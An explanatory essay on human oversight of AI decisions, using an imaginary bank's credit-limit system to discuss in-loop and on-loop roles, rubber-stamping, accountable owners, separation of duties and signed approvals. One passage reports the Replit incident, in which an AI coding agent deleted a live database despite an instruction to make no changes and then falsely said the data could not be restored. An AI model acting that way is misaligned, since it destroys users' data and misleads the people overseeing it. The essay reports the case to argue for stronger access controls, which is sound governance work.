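# Human review of AI decisions: accountable owners, separation of duties and what zero overrides mean

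## What does a human in the loop do, and what are the three design rules?

Human review of AI decisions means having people check what an AI system proposes or does, to stop wrong decisions before they cause harm. Banks, hospitals and public agencies rely on it, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out. The person checking is usually called the "human in the loop", but the phrase covers quite different jobs, some of which give that person very little chance of stopping anything.

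An imaginary bank uses an AI system to propose higher credit limits for its cardholders. One employee reviews the proposals, 500 a month.

### One proposal, from the model to the changed limit

Suppose the system picks out a customer whose credit limit is €2,000. It reads two years of his payments, the income on his file and his other debts with the bank, and estimates how likely he is to fall behind if he can borrow more. It then proposes raising the limit to €3,500. The proposal and a short summary go into a queue, where the reviewer approves, changes or rejects the proposal. If she approves it, the account system, which is separate software, writes the new limit into the customer's record, and he can spend the extra €1,500 that afternoon.

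People at the bank could stop this increase at several points. Before the system runs, somebody decides which customers it may consider and how much it may propose; a cap of €1,000 would have prevented this proposal. The reviewer can reject it in the queue. The bank could hold approved changes overnight, which would give a colleague a few hours to cancel one. Once the new limit takes effect, the bank can lower it again, but it cannot recall money the customer has already spent. Somebody who can switch off the whole system can stop this proposal together with all the others.

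Most of the checking happens in the queue. Five hundred proposals a month is about 24 per working day. If the reviewer spends five minutes on each, they take her about 42 hours a month, which is a full working week, but if she spends thirty seconds on each, they take just over four hours. The bank may end up with the same list of approvals either way.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment tool from the High-Level Expert Group on AI set up by the European Commission, names three ways people can oversee an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation. With a human in command, a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal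 and ethical effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it. At the bank, this would be the executive who can stop using the AI system for credit limits altogether.

The group's wording leaves open whether a person who *can* intervene in every decision must do so, which matters a good deal to the bank. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, settle this by looking at what happens if the person does nothing. On their definition, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, change or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

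The reviewer's two-week summer holiday is a fair test of her role. She was in the loop if no limits changed while she was away, and on the loop if they went up as usual.

The test also distinguishes an approval requirement from a veto window, in which the bank would let each increase take effect after 48 hours unless the reviewer objected. The two are adjacent, at levels 5 and 6, on the scale of automation levels by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them. If the reviewer does nothing, the increase is blocked under an approval requirement but goes through under a veto window.

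People on the loop can also act at different times. A supervisor with a live dashboard can stop an increase before it takes effect. An analyst who reviews last month's changes can only alter how the system treats later customers. Baum and Laux also count someone who sets boundaries for the system in advance as on the loop, provided that person inspects the results and revises the boundaries. They think this kind of control may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to follow each action.

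Human-on-the-loop designs also have a weakness, because something has to prompt the person to look. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to the governance adviser Shankar S, in *Response to Consultation*, the draft gave the example of a person who intervenes when the AI's outputs have a low confidence score. He objects that the score comes from the system the person is supposed to supervise, so a system that is confident and wrong raises no alarm. The objection also applies to the bank. If the reviewer sees only the proposals that the model marks as uncertain, she never sees the model's confident mistakes. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports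 that the FSB's final guidance of October 2026 asks firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A trigger such as the size of the increase would not depend on the model's confidence.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor. In *Humanwashing*, they point out that a loop makes sense for a remotely controlled machine, where sensor readings flow to a controller and commands flow back, but a lending decision has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed without expecting them to act. The researchers worry that companies use the phrase to make a system sound safe when the human in it has no evident effect, which they call humanwashing, after greenwashing. The criticism is fair for most uses of the phrase but weaker against Baum and Laux's definition, because anyone can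 check whether an output takes effect without the person.

### Why clicking "approve" is not yet oversight

Suppose the reviewer approves every proposal within a few seconds. She is still technically in the loop, because no limit changes without her approval. But she would approve a proposal whether it was right or wrong, so her approval protects nobody. Approving outputs without the scrutiny that could lead to a rejection is called rubber-stamping.

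Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor operations consciously and intervene if necessary, is in a position to do so, and does it to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. A person who must click for every decision and does so without judgement does not meet this definition.

Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that oversight is corrective by definition and that an overseer as such therefore stands outside the chain that produces the decision. This is easier to dispute, because *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework they co-wrote, gives the example of a radiologist who provides real-time oversight by correcting errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. She looks a lot like a reviewer in the loop. The label makes little difference in practice, because Baum and Laux accept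 that one person can be both an overseer and a reviewer in the loop. They worry that the two roles conflict. A reviewer who has to keep the queue moving is part of the process, and may lose the distance she needs to question it.

Their remedy is to place someone independent elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues describe two further layers of oversight that could do this. Systemic oversight examines how the AI system behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. At the bank, these checks could go to people who have no queue to clear. An analyst might check each month whether the proposals are drifting towards riskier customers, and a compliance officer might check them against the lending rules.

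To be "in a position" to intervene, a reviewer needs "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive", according to the FSB draft as Shankar S quotes it. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* adds that reviewers may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system. The bank can lose any of these without changing its organisation chart. A reviewer who sees only a one-line summary cannot spot that the file counts the customer's income twice. If she needs a manager's signature to reject but not to approve, approving is easier. If her bonus depends on the number of cases she closes, she has a reason to hurry. Even under good conditions, she may still follow an automated recommendation when other available information contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight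 creates an illusion of human control, in which people are held responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

### Who does what

People arguing about who was in charge of a bad decision often confuse several roles. An opinion piece on the technology site TechFinitive distinguishes four for changes that AI agents make: the actor that technically carried out the change, the person who delegated the authority, the mechanism that allowed this specific action, and the owner who accepted the risk. Much the same distinctions apply at the bank.

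A *mandate* gives an AI system written authority to propose or take certain decisions, within set limits and until a set date. The bank's mandate might let the system propose raising a customer's credit limit by up to €2,000, to no more than €10,000, if the customer has paid on time for a year. This authority might last until 31 December. The *accountable owner* is the one named person responsible for what happens under the mandate, and can change, suspend or end it. At the bank, this could be the head of card lending. The *reviewer*, usually a different person, approves, changes or rejects individual outputs.

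*Authorisation* is deciding that a particular action may go ahead, and *execution* is carrying it out. When the reviewer approves the €3,500 limit, she authorises it, and the account system then executes the change. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject an output or materially change it. Cutting the new limit from €3,500 to €2,500 is an override, but correcting a misspelt street name is not.

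"Mandate" is not yet a standard term for AI systems. The *Glossary* of the Agent Payments Protocol, an open protocol for payments by AI agents, uses it in a narrower, technical sense. An "open mandate" contains constraints but is not yet tied to a particular action, while a "closed mandate" authorises an agent to perform one specific action. The bank's mandate resembles an open mandate, and the reviewer's approval of a single increase is roughly equivalent to a closed one. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning uses the word more loosely when it warns of agents that operate "outside the mandate their operators intended", which need not refer to a written document.

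### The four outcomes of a review

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer approves or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes. The definition of "wrong" should not depend on luck. For the bank, a proposal is wrong if a careful reviewer with the full file and the lending policy would have refused it or changed it materially. It does not become wrong if the customer loses his job a year later and defaults.

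With illustrative numbers, a month at the bank could look like this:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right (480) | Correct approval: 468 | False override: 12 |
| Output is wrong (20) | Missed error: 8 | Caught error: 12 |

Three rates describe the table. The error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong, here 20 out of 500, or 4%. The catch rate, *c*, is the probability that the reviewer overrides a wrong output, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false override rate, *f*, is the probability that she overrides a right output, here 12 out of 480, or 2.5%. A missed error can leave a customer with debts he cannot repay and the bank with a loss. A false override denies credit to a sound customer who could have used it and who may never hear about the override.

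The bank's log contains only the column totals, 476 approvals and 24 overrides. The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer overrides, is 4.8%. The log does not show that eight of the approvals and half of the overrides were mistakes. The override rate depends on *e*, *c* and *f* together, so a low rate can come from an accurate system or an inattentive reviewer.

### The three rules

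Three design rules cover who answers for the system, who else can change a limit, and whether the reviewer pays attention. Adding a reviewer to the queue does not settle these questions.

*One named person answers for each AI system's mandate.* The rule is meant to prevent cases where nobody answers. When a batch of bad increases is discovered, the reviewer can blame the model, the team that built the model can point to her approvals, and the executives who bought the system may say that a human was in the loop all along. FedScoop's piece likewise argues that somebody in government agencies must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails.

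*Whoever can authorise an action cannot also execute it.* Auditors call this separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no single person or system can complete it alone. If the AI system could both approve its own proposals and write to the account records, a single fault or intruder could change thousands of limits. The rule also applies to people, since a reviewer who could enter new limits in the account system could raise a friend's limit.

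*The organisation investigates a record without overrides before accepting it as proof of reliability.* Such a record may mean that nobody examined the recommendations. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, from the trade site People Managing People, observes that a documented override is evidence that a person examined a recommendation, judged it wrong and acted against it. An approval is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer can click to approve a recommendation without examining it. Suppose the bank's log for the month had shown 500 approvals and no overrides. A faultless AI system with a diligent reviewer would produce that log, but so would the system in the table, with its 20 wrong proposals, if the reviewer approved them all unread.

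## Why should one named person answer for an AI system?

Suspending an AI system is hard on the person who orders it. If the bank turns off its credit-limit system for a week, customers wait, lending income drops, and that person has to defend the decision to colleagues who may have seen nothing wrong. If nobody in particular is responsible for that decision, everyone involved has a reason to leave it to someone else. An accountable owner has the power to stop the system and the duty to decide whether to do so.

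### Many hands, and machines that learn

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses. So many programmers and executives helped develop it that the responsibility of the key individuals was hard to identify.

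The same thing could happen at the bank without anyone behaving badly. Suppose a change in a payroll file makes the AI system count some salaries twice, which doubles the share of wrong proposals from 4% to 8%. The vendor sees software that runs normally. The data team knows about the file but not about its effect on credit limits. The reviewer notices a few odd incomes and rejects those proposals. The product committee could suspend the system, but it meets only once a quarter. If the reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, 16 wrong increases get through each month instead of eight, and by the end of the quarter 48 customers have limits they should not have.

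In this story, some people know that something is wrong, but only people who are unaware of it can stop the system. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* describes similar confusion in organisations that take AI risk seriously in general, where staff are unsure exactly who is accountable when a specific product or workflow fails. An owner would not have spotted the payroll error by instinct either, but the reviewer would have known whom to tell, and the owner could have suspended the system the same afternoon.

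The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm done by machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could control it and foresee what it would do. Matthias argued that when a machine changes its behaviour by learning, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. He called this problem the responsibility gap. It seems to be an argument against naming an owner, since the bank would be choosing somebody to blame for events she could not have foreseen.

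The argument is strong against blame, but less so against accountability. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) draws on earlier work to distinguish responsibility, an obligation set in advance, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to others. The head of card lending may have been unable to foresee a particular bad proposal, but she knew that the model could surprise her, and she decided how much it could propose and how soon anyone would check the results. She can explain those choices and change them. If harm occurs despite sensible limits, she still owes the customers an explanation and a remedy, but not necessarily an admission of guilt.

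### Does having to answer for the result make people check?

Another argument for accountability is that people check an automated recommendation more carefully if they expect to explain themselves afterwards. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known test of this idea.

In an earlier experiment from the same research programme, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges did not. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed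 it 3.92 times on average. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed recommendations commission errors. A reviewer who approves a wrong proposal although the file contradicts it makes a commission error.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task and varied what the students had to answer for. Some expected to justify their overall performance, some the accuracy of their decisions, and others only their response times or how well they tracked a target. A comparison group had nothing to justify. Students who had to answer for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors. Having to answer for response times or tracking did not reduce these errors.

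So it matters what people have to answer for. A reviewer who must explain each month why she cleared only 400 of 500 cases is accountable for how many cases she clears, and nothing in this experiment suggests that that kind of accountability will make her catch more errors.

Professional pilots responded less than students did when experimenters held them accountable. In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, accountability imposed this way had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same pattern among students and pilots. But careful people may simply be more inclined to say that they feel accountable, so the pattern does not prove that the feeling caused the checking. The pilots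 may also have already felt answerable for every flight, so that an experimenter's instruction added little. Bank reviewers probably fall between the students and the pilots.

Later tests are few and small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Wilkins found only two earlier published studies of accountability in work with automation, this one and the experiment of 2000, and then ran his own with 40 people playing a simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in the amount of resources they shared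 and in their final scores, but not significantly on most of his other measures.

Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long such effects last, which is a serious limitation for the bank because its reviewer works through the queue for years. The experiments also tested the person doing the checking, not a manager above her, so they support having an accountable owner only indirectly. The owner decides what the reviewers must answer for. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know the views of the person they will answer to. An owner can therefore spoil the effect if reviewers know that she wants more lending, because they may give her what she wants.

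### The estimate of 16.6 days

A case from American health insurance is a good test of these ideas, because many people stood between the algorithm and the decision. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that replaces traditional Medicare, the public programme for older Americans. Many of the insurers hired a company called NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing her with records of six million earlier patients.

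Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health-news outlet STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. NaviHealth's assessments repeatedly cited the prediction, and one of the company's medical directors then cited it when asserting that she had recovered enough to lose coverage. Two days later her insurer, Security Health Plan, issued the denial, and on the 17th day it stopped paying. Her medical notes recorded severe pain, and she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. She spent her life savings while she fought the decision. After more than a year, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment.

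A doctor and an insurer could each have rejected the algorithm's estimate before the denial. But the doctor could rely on the estimate, the insurer could rely on its contractor's assessment, and NaviHealth has maintained that the tool only guides care and does not determine coverage.

UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020, after this happened. Ross and Herman use internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe what changed after the purchase. Case managers ran the algorithm and could recommend a longer stay, but physician reviewers made the final decision. In 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the number of days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

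The target applied to the total days for all of a case manager's patients, which still left little room. One case manager had 27 patients on the list, and the algorithm estimated 17 days for one of them. If the estimate had been the same for all 27, the total would be 459 days and the 1% margin would be less than five days for the whole list. One patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed that margin unless another patient went home early.

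Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said NaviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. The physicians above her had the authority to extend a stay but may not always have used the information staff gave them. According to internal messages that Ross and Herman reviewed, a supervisor told staff that one physician was not necessarily reading everything they wrote. A NaviHealth manager said the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents.

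These employees were individually accountable for meeting numerical targets, but the targets measured how closely they kept to the algorithm's estimate. They should have been accountable for whether the patient still needed care. Under such a target, a case manager who disagrees with the algorithm makes her own results worse. The company also had a named executive in charge of the unit that oversaw NaviHealth while the targets tightened. Having one named person in charge therefore does not guarantee that anyone will stop a harmful practice.

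Some of this is better established than the rest. The judge's ruling on Walter is a finding, but only about one patient's coverage, not the algorithm's general accuracy. The targets come from documents that STAT obtained. UnitedHealth denies that the targets drove coverage decisions and says medical directors make those decisions under Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of individual patients.

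The broader claim, that the algorithm replaced physicians' judgement, is still unproven. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the case against UnitedHealth and NaviHealth as a putative class action, meaning that no judge has yet approved it as one. The plaintiffs claim that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. A judge let part of the case proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the remaining claims concern policy terms that said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

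STAT (2026) reported that a March 2026 court order required UnitedHealth to hand over the names of its internal "AI review board", the identities of all employees who issued Medicare denials, and documents on how NaviHealth assessed staff on their use of the tool. In May the court reset the deadlines for discovery and class certification (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In July the other plaintiffs asked the court to let the executors of William Hull, a plaintiff who has died, take his place. By August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

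### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming one person is that they may become a scapegoat. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

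Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

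Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their coverage in the American press, so she cannot say how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 case, in which the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already spent months establishing the cause. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) reaches a related conclusion, warning that outside observers, such as managers, may overrate a user's contribution and hold her responsible for a bad outcome even when she was right to trust the system. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) argues that decision aids can weaken users' own sense of responsibility. Together, these effects would make a reviewer feel less responsible while her managers held her more responsible.

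In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He says the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and shift blame from the agencies and vendors who chose and built them to the front-line staff who use them. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works.

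Both objections seem to me stronger against relying on a reviewer than against appointing an owner. Three Mile Island's operators and Green's front-line staff had not chosen the systems they worked with. If the bank appoints the executive who chose the AI system and can withdraw it, blame moves towards the person with control. Appointing a junior manager who heard about the purchase afterwards and needs the IT department's permission to switch anything off would create another crumple zone.

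### Authority, information, time and budget

The usual reply to Elish is that an organisation should give the person it holds accountable the authority, information, time and money to act. The cases above fit this reply fairly well. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked information and authority. NaviHealth's case managers knew their patients but could not extend a stay. They had up to 40 patients on a list, and at least one manager said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

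Other cases show that the list is incomplete. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. She thinks the pilots had enough information to recover. But two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and the cockpit design kept each pilot from seeing what the other was doing with the controls. An owner therefore also needs practice. NaviHealth's executives presumably had all the authority, information, time and money they needed, but they had no reason to loosen the targets, since shorter stays saved money.

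The bank has the same problem if the head of card lending earns a bonus on lending volume. Every wrong proposal that goes through counts towards her target this year, and the losses may come after she has changed jobs. The bank could give the mandate to the chief risk officer, who has less to gain from speed, but he did not choose the system and does not run the product. It seems better to keep the head of card lending as owner, make part of her bonus depend on losses from the increased limits over the following two years, and let someone outside card lending suspend the system too. She would still be the one person who answers for the mandate.

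A deputy with the same powers covers the owner's absences. Replacing an owner is harder, because the new owner inherits a system she did not choose and may be reluctant to question it in her first month. If the mandate lapses unless she renews it, she has to decide for herself whether to continue it. The bank should also record who owned the mandate on which dates, so that she does not answer for her predecessor's choices.

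All this takes senior people's time. If each mandate needs two days a month, an executive with ten of them has no working days left for anything else. A bank with dozens of AI systems will have to group the minor ones under broader mandates or run fewer systems. A similar limit applies to the UK's senior managers regime, which assigns responsibilities to named executives in financial firms.

### A mandate for the bank

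The bank's mandate could fit on one page. The names and numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | The system may propose higher credit limits for cardholders who have paid on time for a year. It may not approve a proposal or change a customer's record. |
| Limits | At most €2,000 per increase, a total limit of €10,000 per customer, and 600 proposals a month. |
| Owner | Ingrid Maes, head of card lending. |
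| Deputy | Paul Renard, head of personal loans. He holds all the owner's powers when she is away or does not respond within two hours. |
| Stop conditions | Proposals stop if one exceeds the limits, if the format of an input file changes without notice, if six or more of the 50 files in the monthly check are wrong, or if neither owner nor deputy is available. |
| Review and expiry | The owner reviews the mandate on 1 October. It ends on 31 December unless she signs a renewal. |
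| Change of owner | The deputy takes over for up to 30 days. The mandate then lapses unless a new owner signs it. |
| Owner's powers | She can suspend the system without anyone's consent, tighten its limits, cancel approved increases that have not yet taken effect, and refuse a new version of the model. |
| Owner's resources | Two working days a month, access to complete customer files, and money for the monthly check and a second reviewer. |

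For the monthly check, an analyst draws 50 proposals at random and examines each with its full file. At 20 minutes a file, this takes about 17 hours. If each proposal has a 4% chance of being wrong, the analyst will find two wrong ones on average, and six or more in only about one month in seventy. If the error rate triples to 12%, he will find six or more in about 56% of months. A threshold below six would detect the change sooner but would also more often stop a system that was working normally. Maes has to choose the threshold and explain her choice.

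When a stop condition applies, the system stops automatically. She decides whether and when to restart it, and writes down why. The automatic stop partly protects the bank against her interest in lending volume. It also protects her, because she does not have to justify the suspension to colleagues who want the proposals to continue.

The powers in the mandate may not exist in practice. The bank can test them in the first month by having Maes suspend the system on an ordinary working day while somebody records how long proposals keep arriving in the queue. Renard should do the same while she is on holiday. If only the vendor can stop the system, the bank needs to change the contract before the mandate takes effect.

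## Why separate the power to authorise from the power to execute?

Ingrid Maes can suspend the bank's AI system, but she should not be able to raise a customer's credit limit on her own. Nor should the reviewer or the AI system, because the bank separates the power to authorise an increase from the power to execute it.

### From two keys to separate duties

Bookkeepers divided duties long before computers. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out a related principle, separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that opens with a single key. They credited the point to Roger Needham, who had made it two years earlier. They reasoned that different people, programs or organisations can look after the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient"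 to compromise the information (quoted in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*).

David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business records in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security. They argued that armies mainly wanted to keep secrets, while companies mainly wanted to prevent fraud and error. They recommended that companies let staff change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, and split each operation into parts done by different people. A purchase, for example, involves authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived.

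Clark and Wilson also pointed out that a computer can check whether records agree with one another, but usually not whether they match reality. Somebody has to count the boxes in the warehouse to confirm that the inventory record is right. The bank has the same problem, because a customer's file can be consistent and still show twice his real salary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes separation of duties in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under control AC-5, an organisation identifies the duties that different people must hold and sets their access rights to match. Control AC-3(2) covers dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve the same action. At the bank, separation of duties would apply to every increase, while dual authorisation would add a second reviewer, perhaps only for the largest ones. The Financial Stability Board's guidance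 on AI also mentions dual authorisation, and the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

### Barings Bank

Nick Leeson traded futures in Singapore for Barings, a London merchant bank. He also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades, which let him hide his losses in an error account while he reported profits to London. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned that he could start a transaction and then have it settled and recorded on his own instructions. They recommended that he give up the settlement work, but he kept control of it. Barings collapsed in February 1995 with losses of £827 million.

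A separate settlement manager could have seen that the trades did not match Leeson's reports, but she would have had to compare the two and be willing to object. His managers in London also had clues, since the Singapore office kept asking for large sums to cover its positions, and they sent the money without properly checking what it was for. Splitting the work between two people would not have helped much if the second person had checked as little as they did.

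The credit-limit system needs the same protection for its records. A reviewer who raised a friend's limit could hide the change if she could also edit the log. The person who checks the bank's results should therefore take the data from the account system and compare it with the approvals.

### Four roles and an independent checker

The bank can divide the work like this:

| Role | Can do | Cannot do |
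|---|---|---|
| Owner: Ingrid Maes | Grant, tighten, suspend or end the mandate | Approve an individual increase or change a customer's record |
| AI system | Read customer files and propose increases | Approve a proposal or change a customer's record |
| Reviewer | Approve, reduce or reject a proposal | Change the mandate or a customer's record |
| Account system | Write an approved limit into the customer's record | Create or alter an approval |
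| Independent checker: an analyst who reports to the chief risk officer | Read all files, approvals and changes | Change any of them |

The analyst already examines 50 random proposals a month. He can also use a computer to check, in a few seconds, that every changed limit has a matching approval. If a limit changed without one, somebody has bypassed the reviewer.

This division is compatible with the rule that one named person answers for the mandate. Maes cannot approve or execute any increase, but she can fairly be held responsible for the results because she decides what the system may propose and can stop it. Similarly, a ship's captain answers for the engine room without repairing the engines. The person who answers for the result needs enough power to change how the work is done, but does not need to do every part of it.

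The powers she keeps also carry different risks. Suspending the system or tightening its limits can delay good increases but cannot create a bad one, so she should be able to do either immediately and on her own. Loosening the limits can do more damage, so if she wanted to raise the cap from €2,000 to €5,000 per increase, the chief risk officer should sign as well. Otherwise she could authorise thousands of large increases by rewriting the mandate, even though she could not approve a single one directly.

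### Keeping execution credentials away from the AI system

The AI system should have no password, key or other credential that lets it change a customer's record. Telling it not to make changes is a much weaker safeguard, as an incident at the software company Replit showed in July 2025.

Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make projects easier to restore, and add a mode in which users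 could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Lemkin's ban was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. With separate databases, the agent could have damaged a test copy but not the live data. This is a stronger fix than a firmer instruction because it works even if the agent ignores or misreads what the user tells it. But it does not add a second party to approve changes, so the same problem returns if the agent can later publish its changes to the live system without approval.

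The bank could lose the separation just as easily by giving the AI system the reviewer's login to save time. TechFinitive warns against this practice because the log would then show that a person had made changes she never saw. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a computer grants authority a "principal" and describe it as the unit of accountability. An AI system with its own identity is a separate principal, so the bank can see what it did and cut off its access without locking out the reviewer.

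TechFinitive's article also proposes that an agent should be able to take an action only if a person has delegated it, that person is currently allowed to do it herself, and the organisation's policy permits it. If an employee delegates read access to customer files and then loses that access when she moves to another department, the agent should lose it the same day.

The AI system's access can also grow after the owner signs the mandate. *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026), a master's thesis with a case study at the IT company CGI, argues that a system's practical role can expand when it gets new tools or people use it in new ways. The thesis proposes a versioned record of what the organisation has authorised the system to do. At the bank, the IT department might connect the AI system to the customer database so that it can correct addresses, without noticing that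 the same connection lets it change credit limits. Maes should compare the system's actual credentials with the mandate at every review.

### Tying an approval to one action

Each approval has to apply to one exact change. Otherwise, an AI system without execution credentials could still do damage by attaching the reviewer's approval to a different proposal.

For the earlier proposal to raise a limit from €2,000 to €3,500, the AI system creates a record with the account number, the old limit, the new limit and the version of the mandate. Ordinary software displays these fields to the reviewer. If the AI system wrote the text on her screen instead, she might read €2,500 and unknowingly approve €3,500.

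When she approves, the approval software adds her identity and an expiry time, say 24 hours later, and signs the record with her digital key. The signature lets other software check who approved the record and whether anyone has altered it since. The AI system does not have her key, so it cannot sign for her.

The account system then runs its own checks. It confirms that the signature belongs to a current reviewer and that the mandate is still in force and allows €3,500. It also confirms that the approval has not expired or been used before, and that the customer's limit is still €2,000. If every check succeeds, it writes the new limit to the account and marks the approval as used.

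If somebody changes €3,500 to €3,600 or replaces the account number, the signature no longer matches and the account system rejects the increase. The reviewer would have to approve the new version. If the customer misses a payment that evening, the system should also reject the increase, even though the signature is still valid, because he no longer meets the mandate's condition of a year of punctual payments.

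The reviewer can cut the proposed limit to €2,500 and sign the lower figure. She should not be able to raise it to €5,000 and sign that, because she would then be both proposing and authorising the increase. A higher figure should go to another reviewer.

None of these steps tests whether the increase is a good idea. In the month from the earlier table, the reviewer approved 476 proposals, eight of which were wrong. The account system would execute all 476 as she approved them. Separation stops changes that nobody authorised, but the bank still depends on the reviewer to catch bad proposals.

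### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar design to shopping by AI agents. Google released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the main addition as support for payments when the user is absent. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the alliance's announcement to 28 April. The alliance is using the protocol and a contribution from Mastercard as a starting point for its own payment specifications.

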